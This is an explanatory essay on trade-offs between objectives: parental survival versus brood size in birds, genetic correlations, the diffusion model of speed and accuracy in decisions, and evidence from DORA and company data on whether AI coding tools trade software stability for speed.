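Winder and colleagues gathered 58 estimates from such experiments and 20 from studies of natural variation, covering 30 species. For each, they used logistic regression to estimate how the log odds of a parent's survival change with the number of young. They also expressed brood size as a proportion of the species' average, because average clutches ranged from 2 to 11 and one extra chick is a much greater burden for a bird that normally has two than for one that normally has eleven.

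On that scale, an increase of one average clutch changed the log odds of survival by −0.27 in the experiments, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.50 to −0.04. In the observational studies the change was +0.39, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.71. For a parent with an even chance of surviving, the first figure would mean a chance of about 43% and the second about 60%.

We would expect this if birds differ a lot in T, but the comparison isn't perfect. Winder and colleagues could find observational studies for only 10 of the 28 species in the experiments, plus close relatives of another six. They also mention a different explanation for the natural pattern, that birds may lay fewer eggs in the year before they die because they are already failing.

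An experiment in which more chicks lead to fewer surviving parents is evidence that the two aims conflict, despite the paper's title. Winder and colleagues doubt that the effect is large enough to matter for lifetime reproduction. The experimental estimate was a change of −0.05 in the log odds of parental survival per extra chick, and its interval included zero. A bird that raises two chicks a year and has a 50% chance of surviving each year breeds for two seasons on average and raises four chicks. If a third chick changes the log odds by −0.05, the bird's annual survival falls to about 48.7% and its average to 1.95 seasons, but its lifetime total rises to about 5.8 chicks. In the researchers' projections, even a reduction in survival five times as large produced no net loss in short-lived species with small clutches.

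Lower parental survival is probably not the only drawback that keeps such birds from laying more eggs. Extra chicks may grow up weaker, and the parents may breed less well later. According to Winder and colleagues, the few studies that measured several of these drawbacks found that they favoured the most common brood size only in combination. An experiment that measured only brood size and parental survival would have missed some of them.

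An extra chick isn't a clean change in B, either. McKinnon, Lagisz and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs in avian parental care*, analysed 313 estimates from 62 brood-size studies and found that parents gave more care to enlarged broods and less to reduced ones. But for the same proportional change in brood size, the decrease in care was larger than the increase. If a parent limits the extra care it gives, the chicks bear part of the harm, so the parent's own survival understates the effect of a larger brood. If the parent instead spends longer finding food, T changes along with B. McKinnon and colleagues add that changing the brood may affect how much danger parents perceive from predators.

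The opposite experiment changes T. McKinnon and colleagues cite a study by O'Brien and Dawson in which extra food during the first brood made female eastern bluebirds more likely to attempt a second. This suggests that a shortage of energy was limiting second attempts among the other females.

### Inherited differences

Some of the variation in T between wild animals comes from luck, such as a good territory or a mild spring. Evolution can only act on inherited differences, so biologists also estimate genetic correlations, which measure whether the genes that raise one trait tend to raise another. They do this by comparing relatives. For example, if the sisters of long-lived flies lay more eggs than other flies, the genetic correlation between lifespan and egg-laying is probably positive.

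Chang, Moiron and colleagues (2023), in *What is the meta-analytic evidence for life-history trade-offs at the genetic level?*, collected 1,356 of these correlations from studies of animals. They expected survival to have negative genetic correlations with growth, body size, early maturity and fertility. The average over 543 estimates was +0.19, with a confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.31. For growth and fertility the average was close to zero, but it was based on only 17 estimates, with an interval from −0.35 to 0.46.

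The positive average is uncertain. When Chang and colleagues allowed for the precision of each estimate, it fell to 0.11 and its interval included zero. The estimates also varied so much that a new one could plausibly fall anywhere from about −0.76 to 0.88. Most of the estimates came from insects, and about nine in ten of those involving survival came from laboratories, where animals can usually eat as much as they like. Chang and colleagues cite experiments on oysters and seed beetles in which the genetic correlation between lifespan and fecundity changed from positive to negative when food was scarce.

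Looking at genes doesn't remove the problem of T, because animals can inherit an ability to acquire more. *Consequences of Hierarchical Allocation for the Evolution of Life-History Traits* (Worley, Houle and Barrett, 2003) summarises an argument from David Houle's *Genetic Covariance of Fitness Correlates* (1991). Many traits affect how well an organism gathers resources, so more genes are likely to influence the total than its division between any two uses. Inherited variation in T may therefore exceed inherited variation in B, and then the genetic correlation can be positive for the same reason as the ordinary one.

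Sometimes the choice of measures adds to the correlation. *Lifetime fitness and annual survival are heritable and highly genetically correlated* reports high genetic correlations between measures of survival and fertility in wild baboons. As explained in the paper, a baboon stops reproducing when it dies, so living longer increases its total number of offspring even if each birth shortens its life a little.

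### Breeding for one trait

A stricter test is to breed for one trait over several generations and see how another changes. *Genetic links between post-reproductive lifespan and family size in Framingham* describes this as the standard of evidence for trade-offs in laboratory organisms, but one that researchers can't meet in humans. Selective breeding resembles optimisation more closely than the other tests do, because the breeder repeatedly keeps the organisms that score best on one objective.

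Worley and colleagues used simulations to find out how reliable the test is when organisms divide their resources more than once. A plant whose flowers are both male and female, for instance, first divides its resources between growth and reproduction, then divides the reproductive part between pollen and seeds. Even if all plants have the same total, they differ in how much they set aside for reproduction. The covariance formula applies again to pollen and seeds, with that amount in place of T.

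In one of their cases, each plant has 10 units of resources and on average gives 40% to reproduction, of which 70% goes to pollen. If the variance of the reproductive share is 0.003 and the variance of the pollen share is 0.0003, the covariance between pollen and seeds is +0.058 and the correlation is about 0.83. Swapping the two variances gives a covariance of −0.042 and a correlation of about −0.74. With either set of variances, every unit of reproductive resources that goes to pollen is lost to seeds.

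The researchers then simulated breeding only from the top 15% of plants on one of these traits. If plants differ mainly in how much they put into reproduction, the ones with the most pollen tend to have more seeds too, and so do their descendants. The resources for both come from growth, which a breeder who measured only pollen and seeds wouldn't notice. The trade-off between pollen and seeds appears later, because M in the formula rises with the reproductive share, and the negative term grows with the square of M.

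When the variance of the first share was less than three times that of the second, the two traits generally began to move in opposite directions within 20 generations, and sometimes within five. At higher ratios, this took longer. Worley and colleagues note that most selection experiments last fewer than ten generations.

Selection experiments on real organisms have given mixed results. Worley and colleagues cite one on the plant *Spergularia marina* in which two or three generations of selection were enough to expose a trade-off between female and male investment. In another they cite, seven generations of selection on egg size in fruit flies revealed no trade-off with egg number, although other evidence for such trade-offs is strong. *Selective Breeding for Voluntary Wheel-Running Behavior in Mice* found that breeding mice to run more did not reduce their lifespan or lifetime reproduction.

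Hidden variation in T should not be assumed to explain every such failure, because if a negative correlation shows a trade-off and a positive one shows a hidden trade-off, no result could count against the theory. A reviewer of Winder and colleagues argued more simply that some individuals perform better at everything in their environment, and cited guppies, killifish and fruit flies in which the expected cost of reproduction was missing. To defend the hidden trade-off, a biologist would have to show that the cost appears once T is held constant or food is scarce, as it did in the oysters and beetles.

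### What counts as a trade-off

Some of the disagreement arises because "trade-off" has several meanings. *A review on trade-offs at the warm and cold ends* describes three kinds distinguished by the biologist Stephen Stearns. In a physiological trade-off, two functions compete for resources within one organism. In a microevolutionary trade-off, genes that make one trait better for survival and reproduction tend to make another trait worse for them. A macroevolutionary trade-off is a negative association among species or larger lineages. A positive genetic correlation within a population is a reason to doubt that a microevolutionary trade-off exists there, but the other two kinds may still exist. Across bird species, for example, those with larger clutches tend to have shorter lives.

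Another objection, from plant ecology, is that researchers use "trade-off" too loosely. They often report one when two traits are negatively correlated across species, but in a true trade-off, more of one thing has to mean less of the other. In the worldwide leaf measurements that Ian Wright and colleagues published in 2004, leaves that are heavier for their area tend to photosynthesise more slowly per gram. Yet species whose leaves all weigh 100 grams per square metre can differ tenfold in that rate, because they differ in other properties too.

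The objection applies differently where a limit exists but most species are far from it. Perhaps no plant can tolerate both extreme heat and extreme cold. A graph of the two tolerances would then show a cloud of species with an empty corner, and only the species along the edge facing that corner would have to give up some of one tolerance to gain more of the other. That edge is much like a Pareto front. A species inside it, like the software team at (3,3), could still improve on both measures.

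One proposed remedy is to compare species in pairs and count the pairs in which one species is significantly higher on one trait and significantly lower on the other. This is a good check on a weak negative trend, but it would miss the trade-off in van Noordwijk and de Jong's model. The organism with 6.5 units of each trait and the one with 3.5 of each would count as a pair without a trade-off, although both face a strict one. The poorer organism lacks the resources to reach the richer one's levels. Two observations are good evidence about whether traits conflict only if the same organism could have had either combination.

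### Finding the shared budget

Anyone choosing objectives from observational data should therefore ask what corresponds to T. It might be money, skill, computing power or time, and it seems to matter in timed decisions and software teams as well as in birds. If total capacity varies a lot between cases, that variation can hide the competition between objectives for a share of each case's capacity.

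The natural remedy is to compare cases with the same T. Among organisms in the model that have exactly 10 units, growth and reproduction have a correlation of −1. But the investigator has to measure T separately, for instance as food eaten or money spent, rather than by adding the two traits together. Comparing cases with the same sum would make any two quantities negatively related, even unrelated ones, because one could only be larger if the other were smaller.

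Raising T improves both objectives, so an optimiser that can raise it will probably do so, and for a while the two will rise together in its record. Once every candidate has about as much as it can get, candidates will differ mainly in how they divide it. If the organisms in the example all acquired about 14 units, with a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between growth and reproduction would be −0.77 instead of +0.35. A designer who had kept both objectives would have lost little up to that point, and could still influence how the system divides what it has.

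## Speed and accuracy in timed decisions

To test whether speed trades off against accuracy, psychologists give a person a long series of simple choices, ask for quick answers in some stretches and careful answers in others, and compare the two. Biologists can't similarly ask a wild bird to put more into breeding one year and less the next. People usually make more mistakes when they hurry, and *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) describes the same tendency in insects, rodents and primates. Because each person is compared only with themselves, differences in ability can't hide the effect, as differences in total resources did among the birds.

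### The same person under two instructions

*The Diffusion Decision Model* (Ratcliff and McKoon, 2008) describes a typical experiment with 14 students. On each trial, a student watched dots on a screen. Between 5% and 35% of the dots moved together to the left or right while the rest jumped at random, and the student pressed a key to show which way the group was going. At the start of each block of 96 trials, the student read an instruction to respond either as quickly or as accurately as possible.

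When asked to be quick, students cut their median response times by 120 to 200 milliseconds, depending on the difficulty of the display. Their accuracy fell by 0 to 6 percentage points. Speed and accuracy conflict for any display on which accuracy fell.

In another experiment, Ratcliff and McKoon asked 15 students to be both quick and accurate throughout, and varied only the display. As the share of dots moving together rose from 5% to 50%, accuracy rose from 58% to 94% and the mean response time fell from about 660 to 550 milliseconds. Speed and accuracy improved together. The diffusion model, which Ratcliff introduced in 1978, accounts for both results.

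### How the diffusion model works

The model treats a decision as a running total of noisy evidence. The total starts midway between two boundaries a distance a apart, one for each answer. It moves towards the correct boundary at an average rate v, called the drift rate, while random noise of size s pushes it back and forth. When the total reaches a boundary, the person gives the answer for that boundary. The person makes an error when noise carries the total to the wrong boundary. The response time is the decision time plus the time taken to see the display and press the key.

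After t seconds, drift has moved the total by vt on average, and the noise has a standard deviation of s√t. Since t grows faster than its square root, the evidence becomes more reliable the longer the person waits. Boundaries that are further apart make the person wait longer. In the simplest version of the model,

error rate = 1/(1 + exp(va/s²))

mean decision time = (a/2v) · tanh(va/(2s²)),

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. With s = 0.1, these formulas give the following results.

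| Drift rate v | Boundary distance a | Errors | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 11.9% | 0.19 s |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.8% | 0.48 s |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 4.7% | 0.15 s |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2% | 0.33 s |

At a drift rate (v) of 0.2, raising the boundary separation (a) from 0.1 to 0.2 removes most of the errors but makes decisions take two and a half times as long. Raising v to 0.3 while keeping a at 0.1 makes decisions both faster and more accurate.

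This is true in general. If a rises while v and s stay the same, va/s² rises, so errors fall, and both factors in the time formula rise, so decisions take longer. With x = va/(2s²), the mean decision time is (a²/4s²) · tanh(x)/x, and tanh(x)/x falls as x grows. A higher drift rate v, with a and s fixed, therefore always shortens decisions as well as reducing errors.

Bogacz, Brown and colleagues explain in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making* that a different rule for when to stop can't remove the trade-off, because the diffusion process is the most accurate procedure for a given speed and the fastest for a given accuracy. For example, someone with a drift rate of 0.2 who always stopped after exactly 0.19 seconds and chose whichever answer was ahead would be wrong about 19% of the time. The error rate is 11.9% for someone with the same drift rate who takes the same time on average but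 waits for a boundary. So when all the decisions are equally hard, the possible boundary settings trace out the Pareto front. Changing the boundary setting a moves a person along this front, while changing the drift rate v shifts the whole front.

Ratcliff and McKoon could fit their results by changing one quantity at a time. In the experiment on difficulty, only the drift rate had to vary, from 0.042 for the hardest display to 0.369 for the easiest. In the experiment on instructions, only the boundary distance had to differ, at 0.109 when students hurried and 0.152 when they took care. With these distances and the drift rate for the easiest display in that experiment, 0.206, the simple formulas give about 10% errors for hurried responses and 4% for careful ones. Adding the 0.41 seconds that they estimated for seeing and responding gives mean response times of about 0.63 and 0.75 seconds.

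In *Dissociable mechanisms of speed-accuracy tradeoff during visual perceptual learning*, Zhang and Rowe (2014) had six people each make 672 decisions about moving dots on each of six days, half under instructions to be fast and half under instructions to be accurate. Every day, the group was slower and more accurate when asked for accuracy, so speed and accuracy did trade off. But over the first five days the group also became both faster and more accurate with practice, so someone who looked only at the daily averages might conclude that there was no tradeoff.

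In the fitted model, practice raised the drift rate and brought the boundaries closer together, so people used part of their improvement to respond faster. When the dots moved in new directions on the sixth day, the drift rate fell but the boundaries stayed close, and people kept responding quickly but made more mistakes.

### Comparisons between people

In the table, when two people both set a at 0.1, the one with a drift rate of 0.2 is slower and makes more errors than the one with a drift rate of 0.3. When two people both have a drift rate of 0.2, the one who sets a at 0.2 is slower but more accurate than the one who sets it at 0.1. All of them would make more errors if they hurried. Whether slower people are more or less accurate depends on whether people differ more in the quality of their evidence or in their caution.

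Slower people have tended to be more accurate in some studies and less accurate in others. In *Individual differences in speed–accuracy trade-off influence social decision-making in dyads*, the correlation between people's mean response times and their accuracy was 0.57, so slower people tended to be right more often. In *Are Faster Participants Always Faster?*, a study of picture-naming speed, the faster participants tended to be more accurate, with or without time pressure. This link was especially strong among the stroke patients in *Neurally dissociable cognitive components of reading deficits in subacute stroke*. In three of four tasks, the correlation between response time and accuracy was between −0.75 and −0.77, although each was based on only about a dozen patients.

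*On dueling multi-act arithmetic* found that speed and errors were related in opposite directions within one experiment. People did arithmetic either alone or in competition. Competition made them faster and slightly increased their errors, as expected from a trade-off. But among people who were competing, the slower ones made more errors, with a correlation of 0.43 on easy problems and 0.25 on hard ones. When people worked alone, there was almost no correlation.

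Researchers sometimes use a correlation across people to check for a trade-off. *Predicting Stroop Effect from Spontaneous Neuronal Activity* reports a correlation of −0.37 between response time and accuracy and infers minimal trade-off between speed and accuracy. This doesn't follow, because any participant might still have made more errors by hurrying.

A correlation in the expected direction can mislead too, because people may be more cautious when their evidence is poor. *Sequential sampling models with variable boundaries and non-normal noise* found that participants set their boundaries further apart in a harder task. Suppose one person in the table has v = 0.2 and a = 0.2, and another has v = 0.3 and a = 0.1. The first is slower by 0.33 seconds and makes 2.9 percentage points fewer errors, so greater accuracy seems to require the extra time. But if the second person raised a to 0.2,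 they would make even fewer errors than the first and take only 0.18 seconds longer than they did before.

Comparing a person's quick and slow responses under the same instruction doesn't show whether speed and accuracy trade off either. In the simplest model, errors take as long on average as correct answers. Van Maanen, Katsimpokis and van Campen (2018) explain in *Fast and slow errors* that an instruction to hurry can increase errors while leaving them equally common among quick and slow responses. Speed and correctness are then unrelated from one decision to the next, even though the person faces a strict trade-off.

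People often depart from this pattern, and not always in the same direction. In *Modeling Response Times for Two-Choice Decisions*, Ratcliff and Rouder (1998) had three people each judge the brightness of 8,160 images. When one of them, K.R., tried to be accurate, errors on the easiest images took 350 to 400 milliseconds, compared with about 450 for correct answers. On harder images, errors took 900 to 1,000 milliseconds, compared with 750 to 850 for correct answers.

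Slow errors can come from mixing easy and hard decisions. Ratcliff and Rouder give an example in which half the decisions take 400 milliseconds and are 95% correct, and the other half take 600 milliseconds and are 80% correct. Most of the errors come from the slow half, so errors average 560 milliseconds and correct answers 491. Quick errors can arise when the running total sometimes starts closer to the wrong boundary.

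*Regulation of the decision threshold by the locus coeruleus* reports more than 514,000 decisions by 32 rats judging which of two lights was flashing more often. Most rats were more accurate when they waited longer, and the paper treats this as evidence of a trade-off. There probably is one, since each flash gave the rats more information. But the simple model wouldn't produce that pattern if its boundaries and starting point were fixed, so something, perhaps the rats' caution, must have varied from trial to trial.

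### Whether instructions change only the boundaries

The case for separating the two kinds of change assumes that instructions affect only the boundary distance, a. Zhang and Rowe found that this was true only after practice. In the first session, people also had a higher drift rate when asked to be accurate, and for the first three sessions they spent longer on the parts of the response outside the decision. They also cite a reanalysis of Ratcliff and Rouder's data by Vandekerckhove and colleagues, in which a model that let both drift rate and boundary distance change fit the results better than one that let only boundary distance change.

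Other studies disagree about whether telling people to hurry changes the drift rate. *Vision for the blind* lists six studies in which people told to hurry had lower estimated drift rates, and calls these the most challenging findings for the usual assumption. *Autistic and non-autistic children's perceptual decision-making in visual orientation and motion tasks* found strong evidence that instructions changed the boundaries and the time spent outside the decision, but its data favoured no change in drift rate by about 14 to 1.

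If hurrying does make the evidence worse, an experiment that tells people to hurry overstates how much accuracy they must give up for speed. Suppose someone with a drift rate of v = 0.2 reduces the distance between the boundaries from 0.2 to 0.1, but the drift rate also falls to 0.15. Errors rise from 1.8% to 18.2%, and the mean decision time falls to 0.21 seconds. With the drift rate unchanged, the person would have made 11.9% errors and been slightly faster. Speed and accuracy still conflict, but part of the lost accuracy was avoidable.

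The lower drift rate may instead be a by-product of the model. Zhang and Rowe describe a proposal by Rae and colleagues that evidence gets better during a decision, in the same way whatever the instruction. A person in a hurry then uses mostly the early, poorer evidence, and a model that assumes a constant drift rate will give a lower estimate. If this is right, the extra errors are a real part of the trade-off between speed and accuracy, and the person hasn't become worse at the task.

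An error rate and a mean response time also can't determine three unknowns: the drift rate, the boundary distance and the time spent outside the decision. Ratcliff and McKoon therefore fit the whole spread of response times. In the experiment on instructions, harder displays slowed the fastest responses by 30 milliseconds or less, whereas instructions to be accurate slowed them by 40 to 100. That difference helps to distinguish poor evidence from caution, but only if the model is roughly right. According to *Linear Deterministic Accumulator Models of Simple Choice*, in a related model where two totals race each other, a change in either the boundary or how much the starting points vary could explain the effect of instructions.

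Even within the diffusion model, the data can't determine the size of the noise. If v, a and s all double, both formulas give the same results, so researchers fix s, usually at 0.1. This can distort comparisons between people. Suppose two people have the same drift rate of 0.2 and the same boundary distance of 0.1, but s is 0.1 for the first and 0.05 for the second. If researchers fix s at 0.1 for both, they will estimate v = 0.4 and a = 0.2 for the second person, who will seem to have better evidence and to be more cautious, although the two people differ only in noise.

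### Choosing what to maximise

An optimiser that controls the boundaries and has speed as its only objective will bring them together until the decision takes no time and half the answers are wrong. If accuracy is its only objective, it will keep moving them apart, even when the gain is small. With v = 0.2, going from a = 0.2 to a = 0.4 adds about half a second to each decision and lowers the error rate by at most 1.8 percentage points. Raising the drift rate is the one change that helps with both objectives, but neither optimiser gains much from it, because the fast one's answers don't depend on the evidence and the accurate one can make up for weak evidence by taking longer.

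A common compromise is to maximise the number of correct answers per unit of time:

(1 − error rate)/(mean decision time + other time per decision).

Bogacz, Brown and colleagues prove that there is always a boundary setting that maximises this rate. With a drift rate of 0.2 and 1 second for the other time, the best distance between the boundaries is about 0.098, which gives 12% errors and 0.74 correct answers per second. If the drift rate rose to 0.3 and the boundaries were reset to their new optimum, there would be 0.83 correct answers per second, so this optimiser does gain from better evidence.

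Maximising the rate selects one point on the front, but speed and accuracy still conflict, and the selection depends on details that may have little to do with how much anyone minds a mistake. If the other time rises from 1 to 3 seconds, the best boundary distance becomes about 0.154 and errors fall to 4.4%, because hurrying now saves a smaller share of the total time. The formula also counts an error only as wasted time. If each error instead cancels one correct answer, the best setting with 1 second of other time has 5.3% errors rather than 12%. A designer who maximises the rate should therefore first decide how heavily to penalise a wrong answer.

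Bogacz, Hu and colleagues tested whether people choose the boundaries that maximise this rate (*Do humans produce the speed-accuracy tradeoff that maximizes reward rate?*, 2010). The 30–50% of participants who earned the most behaved as the theory predicts. This is weaker evidence for the theory than it seems, because people who come close to maximising the rate will tend to earn the most. The others set their boundaries too far apart. They may have been allowing for uncertainty about timing, or they may have valued accuracy as well as reward, in which case accuracy was a hidden objective.

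## Speed and stability in software delivery

DORA's best-known claim is that software teams don't have to trade speed for stability. DORA is a research programme that joined Google Cloud in 2018. It grew out of work that Gene Kim, Nicole Forsgren and Jez Humble did in 2013, which suggested that releasing software several times a day was feasible and that reliability seemed to require smaller, more frequent releases. In his foreword to DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), Kim recalls that a little over a decade ago a release took hundreds of error-prone manual steps, and many companies dared to do one only about once a year.

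### The case that the trade-off is a myth

DORA measures speed, which it calls throughput, by how long a change takes to get from the shared code to users, how often the team releases changes, and how quickly the team recovers when a release fails. It measures instability by the share of releases that need immediate repair and the share that the team hadn't planned but made because something had broken.

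For DORA's 2025 report, nearly 5,000 technology professionals answered a survey between 13 June and 21 July. They chose their answers from broad bands. About 32%, for example, said that a change took between one day and one week to reach users, so a team that went from six days to two would have stayed in the same band. DORA then sorted the respondents into seven groups by throughput, instability and six other factors, such as burnout and the success of the product. The two largest groups, each with 20% of respondents, do well on both throughput and stability. Another 10% do badly on both. DORA cites this as evidence that the trade-off between speed and stability is "a myth".

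If their answers are accurate, the two groups show that a team can be both fast and stable. But, as with the manufacturing plants, they don't show what one of those teams would lose by going faster still, because better tests or more experienced programmers may be improving both speed and stability. The measures may also strengthen the correlation between speed and stability. A team whose failures are minor will recover from them quickly, which raises its throughput score. And since the same person answers all the questions, someone who is pleased with their team may rate it too highly on everything.

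The pattern has exceptions. DORA describes 15% of respondents as "stable and methodical", with reliable systems but relatively low throughput. It cites another group, 7% of respondents, as a warning about speed without stability, but also describes that group's throughput as low.

A better argument for DORA's claim is that releasing more often can itself make software more stable, at least for teams that automate their testing. A team that releases every day puts fewer changes into each release than one that releases every month, so it can check each release more easily and has fewer possible causes to investigate if something breaks. Better tests would shift the whole Pareto front, as a higher drift rate does in timed decisions. But a team with excellent tests could presumably still release a little sooner by skipping some of them. DORA's claim is therefore plausible if it means that most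 teams could improve on both measures, but much less plausible if it means that speed and stability never conflict.

### What DORA found about AI

AI coding tools are one way to try to deliver software faster. From its 2024 survey, which had 3,000 respondents according to TechTarget's *Google DORA*, DORA estimated that throughput was 1.5% lower and instability 7.2% higher for every 25% increase in AI adoption. In 2025, people who had adopted AI more fully reported higher throughput, but still higher instability.

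DORA's 2025 report repeats the 2024 figures without a margin of error. It charts its own estimates in standardised units with 89% credible intervals, which are ranges that have an 89% chance of containing the true effect under the statistical model. The chart's scale runs only from −0.05 to 0.20, so the differences are modest. DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) points out that the effect on instability is the second largest of the ten on the chart. The effect on throughput is smaller.

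DORA suggests that the results changed between the two years because the tools improved and people and organisations learned to use them. But the change is hard to interpret because DORA also introduced a new measure of AI adoption in 2025, which combines how much people relied on AI, how often they turned to it and how much they trusted its output. People who trust the output more may check it less, so some of the link with instability could come from trust rather than use.

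The finding that AI makes delivery faster but less stable is compatible with the finding that faster teams break less. Suppose team A makes 10 releases a month, of which 12% fail, and team B makes 40, of which 4% fail. After both adopt AI, A makes 12 releases and 14% fail, while B makes 48 and 5% fail. Each team has gained speed and lost stability, but B is still faster and more stable than A, so a survey before or after the change would support the claim that faster teams break less. *DORA 2025* (Harvey, 2025), a review of the year by the programme's lead, describes the AI result as a trade-off, with higher throughput "often at the cost of stability" when a team's foundations are weak.

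However, DORA compared different people with similar traits, environments and processes, rather than the same teams before and after they adopted AI. It estimated how people's answers differed with their use of AI. One developer told its researchers that deadlines had become shorter because stakeholders expected more work in less time. Such pressure might lead people to use more AI, release more often and check less. DORA's estimate of AI's effect would then be wrong, but speed and stability would still conflict, because hurrying would have broken the software.

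DORA found no evidence that instability does less harm to other outcomes when people use more AI. It was testing the argument that AI makes software less stable but faster repairs make up for it. The result is a reasonable reply to that argument, but it doesn't show that the harm from instability outweighs the benefits of extra speed, since people who used more AI also reported better product performance.

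They also reported better code quality, so two possible measures of quality moved in opposite directions. One is the respondent's opinion of the code, and the other is their account of what happened when the team released it.

### Whether the instability is temporary

In its 2026 report on return on investment, which draws on the 2025 survey, DORA treats the rise in instability as a temporary effect of learning. DORA expects a "J-curve", in which performance dips while people learn the tools, review more code and adapt their testing, then rises above its starting point. This may happen, but a survey taken at one time can't show that the dip will end, and DORA has associated AI with more instability two years in a row.

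The report also infers that developers gain more time from AI than they lose to instability, because AI has a larger effect on individual effectiveness than on instability. That doesn't follow, since the effects are in standardised units on two different scales, and a larger effect needn't mean more hours.

Its worked example is more useful, although the figures are assumptions. A company makes 50 releases a year, of which 5% fail, and each failure causes four hours of downtime at $100,000 an hour. With AI it makes 56 releases, of which 6% fail. If failures last as long as before, the yearly cost of downtime rises from $1 million to about $1.34 million. In another example in the report, six extra features bring in almost $1 million. If both examples applied to the same company, it would earn more from the features than it lost to the added downtime, but it would still have given up some stability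 for speed.

The example also shows why a failure rate can be a poor objective. If the rate had stayed at 5%, the company would have had 2.8 failures a year instead of 2.5. The team might report that stability hadn't changed, even though its customers had more downtime.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a company's records instead of a survey. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. Output was measured by the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to the code, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the shared version. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

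Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. To estimate how much of this was due to AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use it, relative to colleagues whose use hadn't changed in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI use at its April 2026 level raised output by a factor of 1.46. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Estimates of the average effect since adoption range from 14% to about 42%, depending on the statistical method.

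The quality measures hardly changed. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier change) declined slightly.

The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them.

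Even the gain in speed depends on how speed is measured. Pull requests the company labelled as AI-authored took about 22% longer to go from first commit (a saved change to the code) to merging or closing than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. DORA counts both the number of releases and the time a change takes as throughput, but here AI raised the amount of work while individual changes probably took longer.

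### Could the measures have shown a decline?

The merge rate couldn't have shown much, as He and colleagues recognise. It measures the share of changes that pass review, and review had become more lenient or automatic. If reviewers approve faulty changes they would once have rejected, the merge rate goes up.

Reverts are better evidence because they happen after merging. But a fault leads to a revert only if somebody notices it and chooses to undo the change rather than fix it with another one. The estimate for individual developers has a further weakness, because it uses the share of a developer's own pull requests that are reverts. If a colleague undoes the developer's faulty change, the revert counts in the colleague's record. The company-wide figure avoids this problem.

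Growth in volume can also hide late reverts. The number of pull requests tripled in a little over a year, or roughly 9% a month. If a fault takes three months to come to light, the revert is counted in a month with nearly 30% more pull requests than the month in which the fault was introduced. A constant rate of such reverts would therefore look more than a fifth lower than it was. AI also wrote most of its code late in the study, with its share of pull requests rising fastest after November 2025, so much of that code was less than six months old when the data ended.

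He and colleagues also looked for repairs. Within 7 or 14 days of merging an AI-authored pull request, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. This check misses any fault that takes longer to appear or that someone else repairs. Bug fixes per developer grew by a factor of 2.6 at April 2026 usage, compared with 1.8 for all pull requests. The researchers couldn't tell whether developers had used AI to clear a backlog of old faults or had been repairing new ones, because they had no records of which fault each fix addressed.

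They conclude that quality didn't drop suddenly, and that their measures miss defects, incidents and the difficulty of maintaining the code. That seems right. The study is good evidence against a collapse, but quality could have declined gradually without much change in any of its measures.

Studies that follow code for longer give mixed results. *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros and colleagues, 2026) compared code by five AI coding agents with code by people in open-source projects. It found that the agents' contributions were associated with more churn, meaning that more of the code was changed later. Churn can be a sign of poor code or of a project that is developing quickly. By contrast, a controlled experiment by Borg and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, found no sign that code written with AI was harder to maintain when different developers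 extended it.

Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, discusses data from 28 million automated workflows run by CircleCI, which sells testing and release tools. Average throughput rose 59% in a year, while the success rate on the main version of the code fell to 70.8%, its lowest in five years. AI use grew over that period, but the figures don't compare teams with and without AI. A failed test also isn't a failure for users. Automated testing can reveal faults sooner, so a team that adds stricter tests can see its success rate fall even as its releases become more reliable.

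### More code than releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, because many developers who appeared not to be using AI might have been using it privately. The effect was largest for the smallest units of work. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own, developers produced:

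| Measure | Multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline down the table to the work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. Depending on the measure, a company could say AI had made its developers 17 times as productive or 30% more productive.

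The table may also help explain why speed from AI differs from the speed of DORA's best teams. DORA's argument for combining speed and stability relies on small changes, and AI seems to be making changes larger. If lines of code rise much more than releases, each release contains more code, perhaps 13 times as much on these averages. At He's company, the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines.

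The study provides little evidence about quality, which Demirer and colleagues had to infer from the number of ratings or downloads that new apps received in four marketplaces. The number of new apps rose, but their total use in the first three months after launch didn't, and a larger share failed to find even a modest audience. The researchers can't tell whether the new apps are worse or people just hadn't found them yet. The figures also wouldn't show a decline in the reliability of apps that already had many users, or of software that companies build for themselves.

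### An experiment that could settle it

A company could settle much of this by randomly assigning changes to a fast route with only automated review or a careful route that also requires human review. The same teams would use the same AI tools on both routes. For at least a year, the company would trace every failure to the change that caused it, regardless of who found or fixed it. It would also ask experts to inspect a sample of changes from each route, without telling them which route each change took, because some faults may not have caused a failure yet.

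If the fast route was quicker than the careful one but led to more failures, speed and stability conflict for these two options. The company could test whether the conflict is avoidable by adding a third route with automated review and better tests. If that route is as quick as the fast one and as reliable as the careful one, the company doesn't have to trade speed for stability.

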